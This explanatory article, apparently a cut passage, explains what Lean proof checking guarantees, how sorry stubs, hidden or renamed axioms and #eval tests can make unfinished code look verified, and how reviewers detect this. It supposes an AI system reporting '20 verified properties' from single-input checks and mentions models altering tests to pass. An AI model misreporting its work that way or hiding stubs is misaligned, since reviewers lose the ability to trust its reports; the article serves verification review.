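# Unfinished proofs, test runs and empty specifications in machine-checked code

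## What does a proof assistant check when it accepts a program?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks proofs mechanically. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long or difficult arguments. Software engineers use them for formal verification, which is proving that a program behaves as intended on every possible input, while a test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

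Lean is one of the most widely used proof assistants. Leonardo de Moura, then a researcher at Microsoft, started the project in 2013, and the current generation is Lean 4. Lean's reference manual describes it as both an interactive theorem prover and a functional programming language. One Lean file can therefore hold both a program and a proof that the program is correct. Lean's acceptance of such a file may or may not mean that the program works, depending on what Lean checked.

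AI systems now write such files in volumes that nobody reads in full. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed parallel AI agents that moved CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, from the older proof assistant Rocq to Lean. The agents produced 396,160 lines in about six weeks, and agents also compared the translated definitions with the originals. Companies are building products on the same technique. Cade Metz of The New York Times names the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, among those that hope to verify the world's software with Lean.

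### A program, a specification, a theorem and a proof

A verified program comes with a specification, a theorem and a proof. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. The theorem is the claim that the program meets the specification, and the proof is the argument for the theorem.

Take a Python function from a banking application, `withdraw(balance, amount)`, which returns `balance - amount`. Suppose that an AI system has translated it into Lean, using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on, the type `Nat` in Lean) for the sums of money, and has added a theorem and two checks:

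```lean
-- Python original:
--   def withdraw(balance, amount):
--       return balance - amount

def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_nonneg (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount := by
  sorry

#eval withdraw 100 30   -- prints 70

theorem withdraw_100_30 : withdraw 100 30 = 70 := by
  native_decide
```

Lines that begin with two hyphens are comments, which Lean skips. The keyword `def` introduces the program `withdraw`, which takes two natural numbers and returns a natural number. The keyword `theorem` introduces a name, then a statement after the colon, then a proof after the sign `:=`. The statement of `withdraw_nonneg`, which is the file's specification, is that the result is at least zero for every balance and every amount. The word `by` opens a proof script, which here consists of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a proof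 not yet written. The `#eval` line runs the function on one pair of inputs and prints the result. The last theorem states that result as an equation, which its proof, `native_decide`, checks by running compiled code.

Lean builds this file.

In larger projects the specification usually has its own definition, often in a separate file, and the theorem refers to it by name. It can still be short. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for data compression, as a Lean program with little human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed buffer returns the original data. The program implements a whole compression format, but the statement of the theorem takes only three lines. It covers every sequence of bytes and every compression level, provided the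 data is smaller than 1024³ bytes (one gibibyte). De Moura attributes this limit to the way Claude constructed the proof. To know what the theorem guarantees, a reader has to read those three lines, including the size limit, but not the proof, which can run to thousands of lines.

### What happens during a build

Running `lake build` starts a build (Lake is Lean's build tool). An editor does the same work in the background while the author types. Lean processes the file one command at a time, from top to bottom, so it processes the definition of `withdraw` before the theorem about it.

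First, a parser turns the characters of the command into a syntax tree. Next comes elaboration, which translates the tree into a term of Lean's core language, a much simpler language than the one people write in. The elaborator fills in whatever the author left implicit. In `balance - amount`, for instance, the minus sign doesn't specify which subtraction to use, because Lean has a separate one for each kind of number. The elaborator looks up the types of the two arguments, finds `Nat` for both, and inserts subtraction for natural numbers. Proof scripts also run at this stage. Each instruction in a script is a tactic, a small program that finds or assembles a piece of the proof and outputs it as a term of the core language.

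The term then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that does the final check of every proof. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the kernel is a type checker. A type checker can check proofs because Lean treats statements as types. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 70 has the type `Nat`, and `withdraw` has the type of functions that take two natural numbers to a natural number. The statement `1 + 1 = 2` is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions that have this type. The tactic `rfl` proves it by producing a term for "this thing equals itself". The kernel computes `1 + 1`, gets 2, and accepts the term because both sides are the same. A faulty tactic might still produce a term for `1 + 1 = 3`, but the term would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it.

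A statement about all balances and all amounts works the same way. Its proof is a function that takes any balance and any amount and returns a proof of the statement for that pair, so one finite term can cover infinitely many inputs.

Tactics can therefore be complicated, experimental or full of bugs without endangering the result. As Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, the kernel rejects any invalid proof produced by the automation around a proof assistant. The same holds for proofs written by an AI system, since the kernel checks the finished term regardless of its origin. The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel itself. De Moura puts the size of a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Lean's own kernel is written in C++, and there are independent versions in Rust and in Lean, so a mistake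 in one can show up as a disagreement with the others.

A separate component, the compiler, produces the code that runs. The kernel and the compiler work from the same elaborated definition, but they receive different versions of it when a function calls itself. The core language has no recursive definitions, so Lean rewrites the recursion into a more restricted form for the kernel. In most cases, this rewriting also proves that the function always finishes. The compiler receives the definition with its recursion intact, because the rewritten form may run at a very different speed from the one the programmer expects. The compiler also accepts some functions about which the kernel can establish very little. These are functions that may never finish, which the kernel treats as opaque, and functions labelled `unsafe`, which bypass the kernel entirely. To keep the two versions of an ordinary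 recursive function consistent, the elaborator proves equations that connect the kernel's version with the definition as the author wrote it.

The compiler generates C code from its own version of the program, and a C compiler that comes with Lean turns this into machine code. The compiler generates nothing for proofs, so an executable that contains `withdraw` contains nothing from the two theorems about it, and it would run the same way if the theorems were missing from the source.

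### Axioms

The kernel checks every proof relative to a set of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A user declares an axiom by writing the keyword `axiom`, a name and a statement, and the name then counts as a proof of that statement. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example that declares `False`, the statement that never holds, as an axiom and then proves from it that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts this proof because the step from the axiom to the conclusion is valid. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, so whoever adds it is responsible for ensuring that it is.

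Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which the manual describes as known to be consistent:

- `propext`, short for propositional extensionality: if each of two statements implies the other, the two are equal, and either can replace the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice`: given only the fact that a type has at least one element, this axiom supplies an element. Lean's library derives the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) from it.
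- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups the elements of a type by some relation, related elements become equal in the new type. In this way 1/2 and 2/4 can be two ways of writing one number.

Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem or function, prints an axiom report covering that theorem or function and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. The manual's example is `nextOdd`, a function that takes a number and returns the nearest odd number at or above it, together with a proof that the result is odd. Its report is `[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`. The report for a finished proof normally lists no axioms other than these three. After the port of CompCert, Wang and colleagues ran this kind of audit over 75,348 declarations and found no others.

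Lean has four more axioms that are not meant for ordinary mathematics. `sorry` uses one of them, `sorryAx`. The other three mark proofs that rely on the compiler, as well as the kernel, being correct.

### Three questions that one build tends to merge

According to the Lean manual's page on validating proofs, a build without errors or warnings guarantees that the theorem's statement has a definite meaning under the notation and definitions in the file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms found there. Concluding that the software is correct would require a yes to three separate questions, though people often draw that conclusion from a successful build alone.

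**Is the proof complete?** The kernel confirms that the proof term has the right type, and the axiom report lists the axioms the term depends on. Together they largely answer the question, at least when the author is honest. The manual puts unreviewed proofs and programs from AI systems in the same class as deliberately misleading code, and recommends further checks for that class.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant, because the author's intention exists only outside the file. Avigad and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that `mul x y` equals `mul y x` for all integers `x` and `y`. The theorem shows that the order of multiplication does not matter, provided that `mul` is multiplication. If someone had defined `mul` as addition by mistake, the theorem would still be true and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but it would show that the order of addition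 does not matter.

Someone has to write the specification before any proof can begin, and that may be an AI system translating from English, ordinary code or another formal language. The port of CompCert shows that such translations can contain many serious errors. The agents first translated definitions and theorem statements from Rocq and postponed most of the proofs. When other agents compared the result with the Rocq source, they found 1,091 theorem statements that had been reduced to just `True`, the statement that always holds. Earlier builds had not exposed these errors. Wang and colleagues had placed the comparison before the main proof effort because proofs of wrong statements would have been wasted work.

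**Is the proved function the one that runs?** A theorem in Lean is about a Lean definition, which may differ from the software in use. Avigad and colleagues worked on a system from the company StarkWare that certifies, for use on a blockchain, that a program has run to completion. Part of the system's code generates large sets of equations. The researchers rewrote the relevant parts of this code in Lean and proved their theorem about the rewritten version. They left out some of the surrounding machinery and included as a hypothesis of the theorem that it works correctly. Readers can see that assumption, but the theorem does not cover whether the rewritten code matches StarkWare's own.

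Everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it claims makes up the trusted base. Its size depends on the claim. Avigad and colleagues use the term for the kernel alone, which suits the claim that a formal statement has a formal proof. Wang and colleagues present a C compiler that people can run, and they need a longer list:

- the Lean kernel and the three standard axioms;
- the definitions that fix what C programs and x86-64 assembly programs mean, and how both interact with the outside world;
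- the Lean compiler, the C compiler that processes its output, and the Lean runtime;
- the unverified parts of the original CompCert that the port still uses, and the tools around them, from the preprocessor to the linker;
- a new piece of unverified code that passes data between those parts and the Lean program.

The trusted base also depends on how Lean code becomes an executable program. SampCert is a Lean development that proves the correctness of random-number samplers for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. Amazon uses it in a commercial service. According to slides from the Lean developers, a purpose-built extraction tool produces the deployed code without using the Lean compiler, so SampCert's trusted base includes that tool instead of the compiler.

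## What does sorry do, and why does the file still build?

In the `withdraw` file, `sorry` takes the place of the specification's proof, and Lean still builds the file with a warning. It would do so even if the theorem were false. For example, someone could add a theorem that `withdraw 100 30` equals 9,999, write `by sorry` as its proof, and get one more warning but no error.

### How Lean accepts a missing proof

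`sorry` is shorthand for a use of the axiom `sorryAx`. According to Lean's manual, `sorryAx` has the type `α` for every `α`, including statements, so it supplies an element of any ordinary type, such as `Nat`, and a proof of any statement, such as `2 = 5`.

When the elaborator reaches `sorry` in `withdraw_nonneg`, it works out the type of the missing proof, here `0 ≤ withdraw balance amount`, and inserts `sorryAx` at that type. The resulting term has the type the theorem states, so the kernel accepts it. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, compares `sorry` to TypeScript's `any` type, which switches off type checking for a value.

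When a declaration contains `sorryAx`, Lean code outside the kernel logs the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'", and warnings do not stop a build.

Lean also inserts `sorryAx` on its own. According to Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, when elaboration fails on part of a term, Lean logs an error and fills the hole with a `sorryAx` marked "synthetic". It omits the usual warning because it assumes there is already an error message. The error makes the build fail, but in an editor the rest of the file still works, and later theorems can use the failed one as if it had a proof.

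### How the gap spreads

Suppose that the AI system adds one more theorem to the file, about two withdrawals in a row:

```lean
theorem two_withdrawals_nonneg (balance first second : Nat) :
    0 ≤ withdraw (withdraw balance first) second :=
  withdraw_nonneg (withdraw balance first) second
```

The proof itself has no gap, since applying `withdraw_nonneg` to the balance left after the first withdrawal is a valid step. Lean gives no warning for this theorem, and the editor shows two blue check marks beside it to indicate that the kernel has accepted the proof. According to Lean's page on validating proofs, these marks appear even when a theorem depends on others that contain `sorry`. Lean warns only at `withdraw_nonneg`, which in a real project may be in another file by another author.

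The project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is a large example. Dillies (2025), in *Silent sorry*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum how to build unfinished projects without warnings about stubs. Kevin Buzzard, who works on the Fermat project, replied with the output of one of his builds, which ends with "Build completed successfully." The line above that lists the axioms used by the main theorem, including `sorryAx`. The project had hundreds of stubs at the time, as everyone in the discussion knew. A reader who saw only the last line could have concluded that Lean had checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

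### Where a stub can sit

A `sorry` in a theorem's proof leaves the theorem unproved but doesn't change the program, because the compiler generates no code for proofs. A `sorry` in a helper lemma also leaves every theorem that depends on the lemma unproved. Proving the lemma completes the proofs of those theorems, but if the lemma is false, they may be false too, and reading their own proofs won't reveal this.

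In a definition, the stub replaces the program. Lean accepts `def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat := sorry` with a warning and treats the result as some unspecified natural number. Every natural number is at least zero, so `withdraw_nonneg` would have a complete proof about a program that nobody had written. Trying to run the program produces an error, which a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the record of the Lean forum, quotes as "cannot evaluate code because 'foo' uses 'sorry' and/or contains errors". If a user-declared axiom takes the place of `sorry`, the definition does not compile. Lean reports that the code generator does not support the axiom and suggests the label `noncomputable`, which is for definitions that are never meant to run.

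If two functions of the same type are both stubbed with plain `sorryAx`, they are equal by definition, so Lean would accept a theorem that they agree even though neither has been written. Lean can keep stubs distinct by giving each one a unique tag.

A stub in a termination proof looks like a small omission but can do more damage. Lean normally requires a proof that a recursive function finishes, for instance because its argument gets smaller at each call. In this function the argument stays the same:

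```lean
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1
termination_by n
decreasing_by sorry
```

The last line should prove that the argument shrinks. With `sorry` in place of that proof, Lean accepts the definition and derives the equation `f n = f n + 1` from it. No natural number equals its own successor, so any statement follows from this equation, including false statements unrelated to `f`. The compiled version of `f` keeps calling itself until the program crashes.

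A `sorry` in a decidability instance can affect both proofs and running code. A decidability instance is a procedure that determines whether a statement holds and returns a proof of the answer. Programs use these instances to evaluate conditions after `if`, and the tactic `decide` uses them to prove statements by computation. Suppose a banking program branches on whether a transaction is valid. If the whole instance is `sorry`, `decide` fails, because `sorry` is an axiom and does not compute to an answer. But an author can also write `isTrue sorry`, which gives the answer "true" and omits only the proof. `decide` then proves that the transaction is valid, even if it is invalid. The compiler discards proofs, including this `sorry`, so the executable also accepts the transaction.

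### Searching for the word, or for the warning

Searching the source for `sorry` is an unreliable way to find stubs. It raises false alarms because the word also appears in comments, in names and in lemmas that the theorem under review never uses. It can also miss stubs that a tactic inserted or that are in an imported library outside the files searched.

In *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, Hanson (2026) posted a proof consisting only of `rfl`. The editor showed no error, but Lean warned that the declaration used `sorry`, and the axiom report listed `sorryAx`. Hanson expected a command-line build to give an error. Another forum member, Robin Arnez, could explain why the proof failed but found the missing error strange.

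Searching the build output for the warning works better than searching the source, because Lean checks for `sorryAx` in the elaborated term, however the source is worded. Lake's `--wfail` option can also make the build fail on warnings. But there are several ways a stub can produce no warning, or one that people overlook.

- **Settings.** The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.22.0* (2025), the notes for that release, introduces an option named `warn.sorry`. It is on by default, and turning it off removes the warning. When forum members were discussing such an option, Kyle Miller asked whether it would break grading scripts whose authors had not expected students to switch off the warning. A script that grades files from an AI agent has the same weakness.
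- **Bugs.** Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, gave two theorems that both state `False` and both have a stub for a proof. With parallel processing turned off, only the first got a warning. Wieser's likely explanation was that Lean had reused an auxiliary lemma, stub included, from the first proof in the second.
- **Volume.** Buzzard complained that hundreds of expected warnings buried the messages he needed to see, and forum members wrote scripts to filter them out.

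Generated documentation may not reveal unfinished proofs either. In March 2025, users in a Zulip thread found that doc-gen4, which produces web pages from Lean projects, did not mark theorems that use `sorry` (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

Mario Carneiro, another participant in the discussion that Dillies started, wrote a short module that suppresses the warnings and tried it on the Fermat project. The build output no longer contained warnings about stubs, but the axiom report for the main theorem still listed `sorryAx`.

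### Reading the axiom report

Since the axiom report also covers imported definitions and theorems, it finds stubs that searches miss. Here are the reports for the `withdraw` file, with Lean's output in the comments:

```lean
#print axioms withdraw
-- 'withdraw' does not depend on any axioms

#print axioms withdraw_nonneg
-- 'withdraw_nonneg' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]

#print axioms two_withdrawals_nonneg
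-- 'two_withdrawals_nonneg' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]

#print axioms withdraw_100_30
-- 'withdraw_100_30' depends on axioms:
--   [withdraw_100_30._native.native_decide.ax_1]
```

The first report is about the program, `withdraw`, which is an ordinary function with no proofs inside it, so it needs no axioms. This shows that the definition is complete, but the function could still compute the wrong amount.

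The report on `withdraw_nonneg` lists `sorryAx`, which means that this theorem or something it depends on is unfinished. The report on `two_withdrawals_nonneg` also lists `sorryAx`, although that theorem's own proof is complete. Neither report shows where the stub is. Batteries, a widely used library that extends Lean's own, has a command for finding it, `#print dependents`. Given the name of an axiom, the command lists the theorems in the file that depend on it and the theorems "to blame" for each dependency.

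The entry for `withdraw_100_30` is an axiom that `native_decide` created for this one calculation. Up to Lean 4.28, the report would have shown general axioms that mark trust in the compiler, such as `Lean.trustCompiler`, instead. The `#eval` line has no report because it doesn't define or prove anything.

A reviewer should therefore compare the whole list with the three standard axioms and ask for an explanation of any other entry. Looking only for `sorryAx` would have missed the last report. Authors can also build the comparison into the file:

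```lean
/-- info: 'withdraw_nonneg' does not depend on any axioms -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms withdraw_nonneg
```

`#guard_msgs` compares Lean's actual output with the expected text above it. While the stub remains, the two differ, so Lean reports an error and the build fails. Lean's manual recommends this check for projects that rely on other people's libraries, because a library update can introduce a new axiom without any change to the project's own files.

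The report can omit axioms when native evaluation is involved. In a March 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Eric Wieser proved a false equation using an axiom that the report did not list.

### Axioms under other names

The mechanism does not depend on the name `sorryAx`. Inoue (2024), in *intentional `sorry`*, wanted to use stubs in teaching examples without the warning. He declared an axiom called `anotherSorryAx` that proves any statement, defined a tactic that applies it, and got no warning. In reply to Dillies, Tomas Skrivan declared a similar axiom, `silentSorryAxiom`, and then redefined the word `sorry` to use it. In a file with his three lines at the top, every `sorry` looks normal but produces no warning, and the axiom report lists `silentSorryAxiom` instead of `sorryAx`.

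Both of these names give the purpose away. An axiom can also have the name and form of an ordinary lemma:

```lean
axiom withdraw_lt (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount < balance
```

When the balance is zero, `withdraw` returns zero, so this axiom implies that 0 < 0, and any theorem follows from that. The axiom looks plausible because it seems to mean that a withdrawal reduces the balance, and Lean builds the file without a warning. The only sign of trouble is the entry `withdraw_lt` in the axiom reports of theorems that use the axiom. A reviewer has to read the axiom's statement and decide whether it is true.

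Stating an unproved lemma as an axiom can be honest. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2022), when the community still used Lean 3, Reid Barton recommended it over declaring a second all-purpose `sorry`. The axiom report then lists the missing lemma by name, whereas `sorryAx` would only show that something was missing. However, the build gives no warning about the axiom. Miller explained to Inoue that the maintainers of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, rely on the warning to catch `sorry` and on a linter, an automatic style checker, to reject new axioms.

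### Legitimate uses of stubs

Many finished proofs started with stubs. An author can write down the main steps, leave each one unproved, and have Lean check that they are enough for the conclusion:

```lean
theorem withdraw_twice_le (balance a b : Nat) :
    withdraw (withdraw balance a) b ≤ balance := by
  have h1 : withdraw (withdraw balance a) b ≤ withdraw balance a := sorry
  have h2 : withdraw balance a ≤ balance := sorry
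  exact Nat.le_trans h1 h2
```

The last line combines the two inequalities. If they could not be combined this way, Lean would give an error there, before the author had spent time proving them. The port of CompCert followed a similar order on a much larger scale. Axiom Math offers a tool that moves the stubs in a proof into separate lemmas, which leaves a list of smaller statements to prove.

Collections of open problems need stubs permanently. One such collection, formal-conjectures, contains mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, and Buzzard counted 495 lines of build output from it in June 2025. In *Per-folder leanOptions*, Dillies (2026) wanted to turn off `warn.sorry` for the files of conjectures but keep it on for the supporting files, which should contain no stubs. This division is sensible because a warning is useful only where a stub is unexpected.

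Benchmarks for AI systems also leave holes for the system to fill, but the stub need not pass verification. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) presents such a benchmark for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each task contains one theorem with an empty proof, and the task counts as well-posed only if Verus reports exactly one error on that proof. An unsolved task therefore fails verification and cannot be mistaken for a finished one.

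A third, more contentious use of `sorry` is to record in Lean, as a stub, a statement that some other tool has proved outside it. Veil, a framework for verifying distributed protocols, hands statements to an SMT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. Shreyas Srinivas brought up Veil in a discussion that Carneiro (2025) had started, *ofReduceBool and all that*, about how hard it is to trace axioms from native evaluation to their source. He said that by default Veil inserts each theorem the solver has verified as a statement with a `sorry`. In a large project this makes the stubs hard to trace, particularly because the inserted theorems do not show up in the editor. He wanted to distinguish these stubs from the ones he had written himself and meant to remove. Carneiro agreed that acceptable and unacceptable uses blend together in the report.

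Nobody replied for Veil. Henrik Böving objected to the comparison, but in defence of a different tool, `bv_decide`, which does not require users to trust a solver's answer. Srinivas's complaint is about labelling, and it holds even if all the solver's answers are correct. A tool could fix this by recording each external result under a separate axiom, as `native_decide` now does, and leaving `sorryAx` for unfinished work.

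### Equivalents in other tools

Other verifiers have similar escape hatches. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that those in Verus are meant for stating trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. Inside a proof, however, they let an author assume the conclusion, and Verus still reports "0 errors". The benchmark's checker rejects any escape hatch that appears in a submission but not in the original task. It also looks for disguised ones, such as `admit` imported under the name `shh` or `assume(false)` hidden inside a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler expands.

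Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the proof assistants Rocq and Isabelle have their own versions of `sorry`. Isabelle has the strictest default. Its `sorry` works while the user develops a proof interactively, but an ordinary command-line build rejects it.

| Tool | Escape hatch | What the tool accepts | Does it warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` | any proof or definition | Yes, unless `warn.sorry` is off |
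| Lean | `axiom` | the stated claim | No |
| Verus | `admit` | the current goal | Reports "0 errors" |
| Verus | `assume` | the stated fact | Reports "0 errors" |
| Verus | `external_body` | a function's promised result, without a check of its body | Reports "0 errors" |
| Verus | `axiom` | a lemma without a proof | Reports "0 errors" |
| Dafny | `assume` | the stated fact | Yes, unless the author adds `{:axiom}` |
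| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | a lemma without a proof, or an assumption marked as intended | No |
| Rocq | `Admitted` | the theorem, as an axiom | No, but `Print Assumptions` lists it |
| Isabelle | `sorry` | any proof | Command-line builds fail unless `quick_and_dirty` is on |

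## What does an #eval check establish?

An evaluation check, such as `#eval withdraw 100 30` in the `withdraw` file, runs a function on chosen inputs and shows the result. This check establishes that the compiled function returned 70 for one pair of inputs. It produces no theorem, so later proofs cannot use the result.

### From expression to printed value

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean*, Lean first elaborates and compiles the expression after `#eval`. It then checks whether the expression depends on `sorry`, runs the compiled code and prints the value. Finally, it discards any auxiliary definitions it made. The kernel does not check the printed value.

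Lean reports the value in a message with the severity "information", which it uses for messages that don't indicate a problem. It has no expected value to compare the result with, because it ignores the comment `-- prints 70`. If a mistake in `withdraw` made the line print 9,999, the build would still succeed.

Lean does not evaluate an expression that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly. The check on `withdraw` still runs normally, even though `withdraw_nonneg`, its specification, has `sorry` in place of a proof. This is because the theorem depends on `withdraw`, not the other way around.

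The refusal protects Lean from programs that need a proof in order to run safely. Here is a function that returns the last entry in a list of balances:

```lean
def lastBalance (history : Array Nat) (h : 0 < history.size) : Nat :=
  history[history.size - 1]'(by omega)

#eval lastBalance #[100, 70] (by decide)   -- prints 70
#eval lastBalance #[] sorry                -- Lean refuses
#eval! lastBalance #[] sorry               -- Lean runs it anyway
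```

The argument `h` is a proof that the array has at least one entry. The compiler erases this proof and generates a lookup that relies on it. With an empty array and `sorry` as the proof, the lookup would read memory outside the array, which can crash Lean itself. `#eval!` overrides the block that `#eval` places on such code, so running it carries that risk. A reviewer who finds `#eval!` in a file should look for a stub that the evaluated function depends on.

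Only `sorry` triggers the refusal. Lean's manual shows `#eval` running the function `nextOdd`, which contains a proof that uses all three standard axioms. `#eval` would also run a function whose safety proof uses a false axiom under another name.

### Checks that can fail a build

`#guard` takes a claim and gives an error if the claim evaluates to false:

```lean
#guard withdraw 100 30 = 70
#guard withdraw 50 50 = 0
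#guard withdraw 200 1 = 199
```

If a later change makes `withdraw` return the wrong result for one of these pairs, the build fails. Putting `#guard_msgs` and the expected output above an `#eval` line has the same effect.

`#guard` leaves no theorem either. Lean's *Init.Guard* warns that the command uses "the untrusted evaluator", so a passing check is not a proof. `#guard` also works only on claims that Lean can settle by computation. The Japanese tutorial page *#guard*, from lean-ja, gives the example that the empty list is contained in every list, whatever the type of its elements. `simp` alone proves this, but `#guard` gives an error because Lean has no procedure for computing the answer.

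A test can also take the form of a theorem:

```lean
theorem withdraw_50_50 : withdraw 50 50 = 0 := by decide
```

`decide` computes the answer "true" and builds a proof from it, and the kernel repeats the computation to check the proof. The tactic `rfl` would work too. Later proofs can use this theorem by name, and its axiom report is empty. It is better evidence than `#guard` because the result doesn't depend on the evaluator. But it still covers only one pair of inputs, and nothing about `withdraw 50 49` follows from it.

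| Check | If the result is wrong | Leaves a theorem? | What does the evaluation? | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `#eval` | The build succeeds and prints the wrong value | No | Compiled code | One |
| `#guard` | The build fails | No | The untrusted evaluator | One |
| Theorem about one input, by `rfl` or `decide` | The build fails | Yes | The kernel | One |
| Theorem about every input in a finite range, by `decide` | The build fails | Yes | The kernel | The whole range |

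### How much three checks cover

An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. The three `#guard` lines cover three of them, or about 0.005%. Banking software is more likely to use 64-bit numbers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion checks per second, testing them all would take about 10²² years. The actual definition uses `Nat`, which has no upper limit, so no finite number of checks could cover every input.

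Suppose that the AI system had misread a rule about large withdrawals and written this instead:

```lean
def withdrawFaulty (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if amount > 100 then balance else balance - amount
```

With this function, a customer who withdraws more than 100 keeps the full balance. It passes all three checks because they use the amounts 30, 50 and 1, but it differs from `withdraw` on 39,525 of the 65,536 pairs, about 60%.

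Three pairs chosen at random would have been more likely to reveal the fault. If a function is wrong on a fraction *p* of its inputs, then *k* independent random tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For `withdrawFaulty` and three tests, that probability is about 6%. The author's pairs did worse because they were all small, round, ordinary withdrawals. An author who has misunderstood a rule is unlikely to pick inputs that would reveal the misunderstanding.

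Random tests are much less likely to find rare faults. If a function is wrong on only one of the 65,536 pairs, a thousand random tests have about a 1.5% chance of finding it. A proof about all inputs would fail even if the fault affected only one pair.

### Why a file full of checks looks verified

Suppose the AI system adds 20 `#eval` checks to the `withdraw` file, often directly below the theorem statements, and leaves `withdraw_nonneg` unproved. The build prints 20 correct values and one warning. When summarising its work, the system could then report "20 verified properties", which readers would expect to hold for every input. Each check covers only one pair of inputs, and `withdraw_nonneg`, which covers every pair, has no proof.

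Rewriting the checks as single-input theorems makes the mistake harder to notice. A script that counts theorems without `sorry` would count all 20, and their axiom reports would be clean. A reviewer has to read the statements to see which are tests, meaning that they contain only particular values, such as 50 and 0, and no variables.

Researchers have built large collections of files with this layout. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used AI models to translate 3,037 programming problems from English into Lean. Each file contains a program, a specification in two forms, `#guard` tests and two theorem statements. One form of the specification is for use in proofs, and the other can be run on test cases. The first theorem states that the program meets the specification, and the second states that the two forms agree. The pipeline left both proofs as `sorry` while producing the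 files, and accepted a file once it compiled, the tests passed and AI judges approved it.

The researchers then measured what these checks had missed. They tried to prove that the two forms of each specification agree, and found errors in 31 problems, about 1%, all of which had passed the tests and the judges. Most of the errors were in the form meant for proofs, which the tests never run. The researchers also reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. The checks had therefore missed errors in about 7% of this sample. The paper clearly identifies the stubs, but someone who saw only a compiling file with passing tests could easily assume that more had been established.

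Tests of the program may also leave the specification beside it unchecked. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems for AI systems, puts theorem statements, `sorry` placeholders and test cases for the program in the same file. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agent systems audit the benchmark. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. The test cases could not have revealed these errors, because they run the program without using the specification. Some test cases were also wrong, and one blocked a correct solution.

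### Comparing a translation with the original

Evaluation checks are good at catching gross translation errors with little effort. The original program already exists, so an author can run it and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results. For example, `withdraw(30, 100)` returns −70 in Python but 0 in Lean, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. The two versions disagree whenever the amount exceeds the balance, which happens for 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. A test of ten random pairs would miss this error only about once in a thousand attempts. The three `#guard` lines miss it because none of them tests a withdrawal larger than the balance.

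The expected values have to come from the original program. If an AI agent runs its own translation and copies the output into `#guard` lines, the checks compare the translation with itself and pass even if it is wrong. The AuxSpec pipeline avoids this by taking expected outputs from reference solutions before any translation starts and keeping them unchanged. It also checks that the `#guard` commands in the finished file match these test cases, so a model cannot get a file accepted by changing a test.

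Failed tests also give an AI system something specific to repair. Only about 35% of the AuxSpec problems passed every stage at the first attempt. The pipeline returned compiler errors, failed tests and the judges' comments to the model, and most of the remaining problems passed within two rounds of repair. But the tests used small inputs, and an AI judge rejected about a fifth of the programs that had passed them all. Running a program on small inputs does not show whether it is too slow or never finishes on some larger input.

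### When checking every input is a proof

Evaluation can prove a general statement if the set of inputs is finite, the statement covers all of it, and the kernel does the evaluation. This theorem states that adding the amount back to the new balance gives the old one, for numbers below 16:

```lean
theorem withdraw_restores_small :
    ∀ balance : Nat, balance < 16 → ∀ amount : Nat, amount < 16 →
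      amount ≤ balance → withdraw balance amount + amount = balance := by
  decide +kernel
```

The sign `∀` means "for all", and each arrow means "if the part before it holds, so does the part after it". `decide` checks all 256 pairs, and the option `+kernel` makes the kernel do the evaluation. The result is a full proof because Lean has checked every case the statement covers.

The proof covers only the range in the theorem statement. The same theorem holds for `withdrawFaulty`, because that function is wrong only for amounts above 100. If both bounds were 256, the theorem would cover every pair of 8-bit inputs and would no longer hold for `withdrawFaulty`, but Lean would have 256 times as many pairs to check.

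Lean can also enumerate fixed-width binary numbers, which have type `BitVec n` if they are `n` bits wide. According to Lean's *Init.Data.BitVec.Decidable*, a statement holds for all numbers with `n + 1` bits exactly when it holds for both values of one bit and every value of the other `n`. Lean repeats this step until no bits are left. Each additional bit doubles the number of cases, and the page warns that the procedure may be very slow for large widths.

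For 64-bit inputs, a proof has to use reasoning instead of enumeration. The general version of the theorem takes one step:

```lean
theorem withdraw_restores (balance amount : Nat) (h : amount ≤ balance) :
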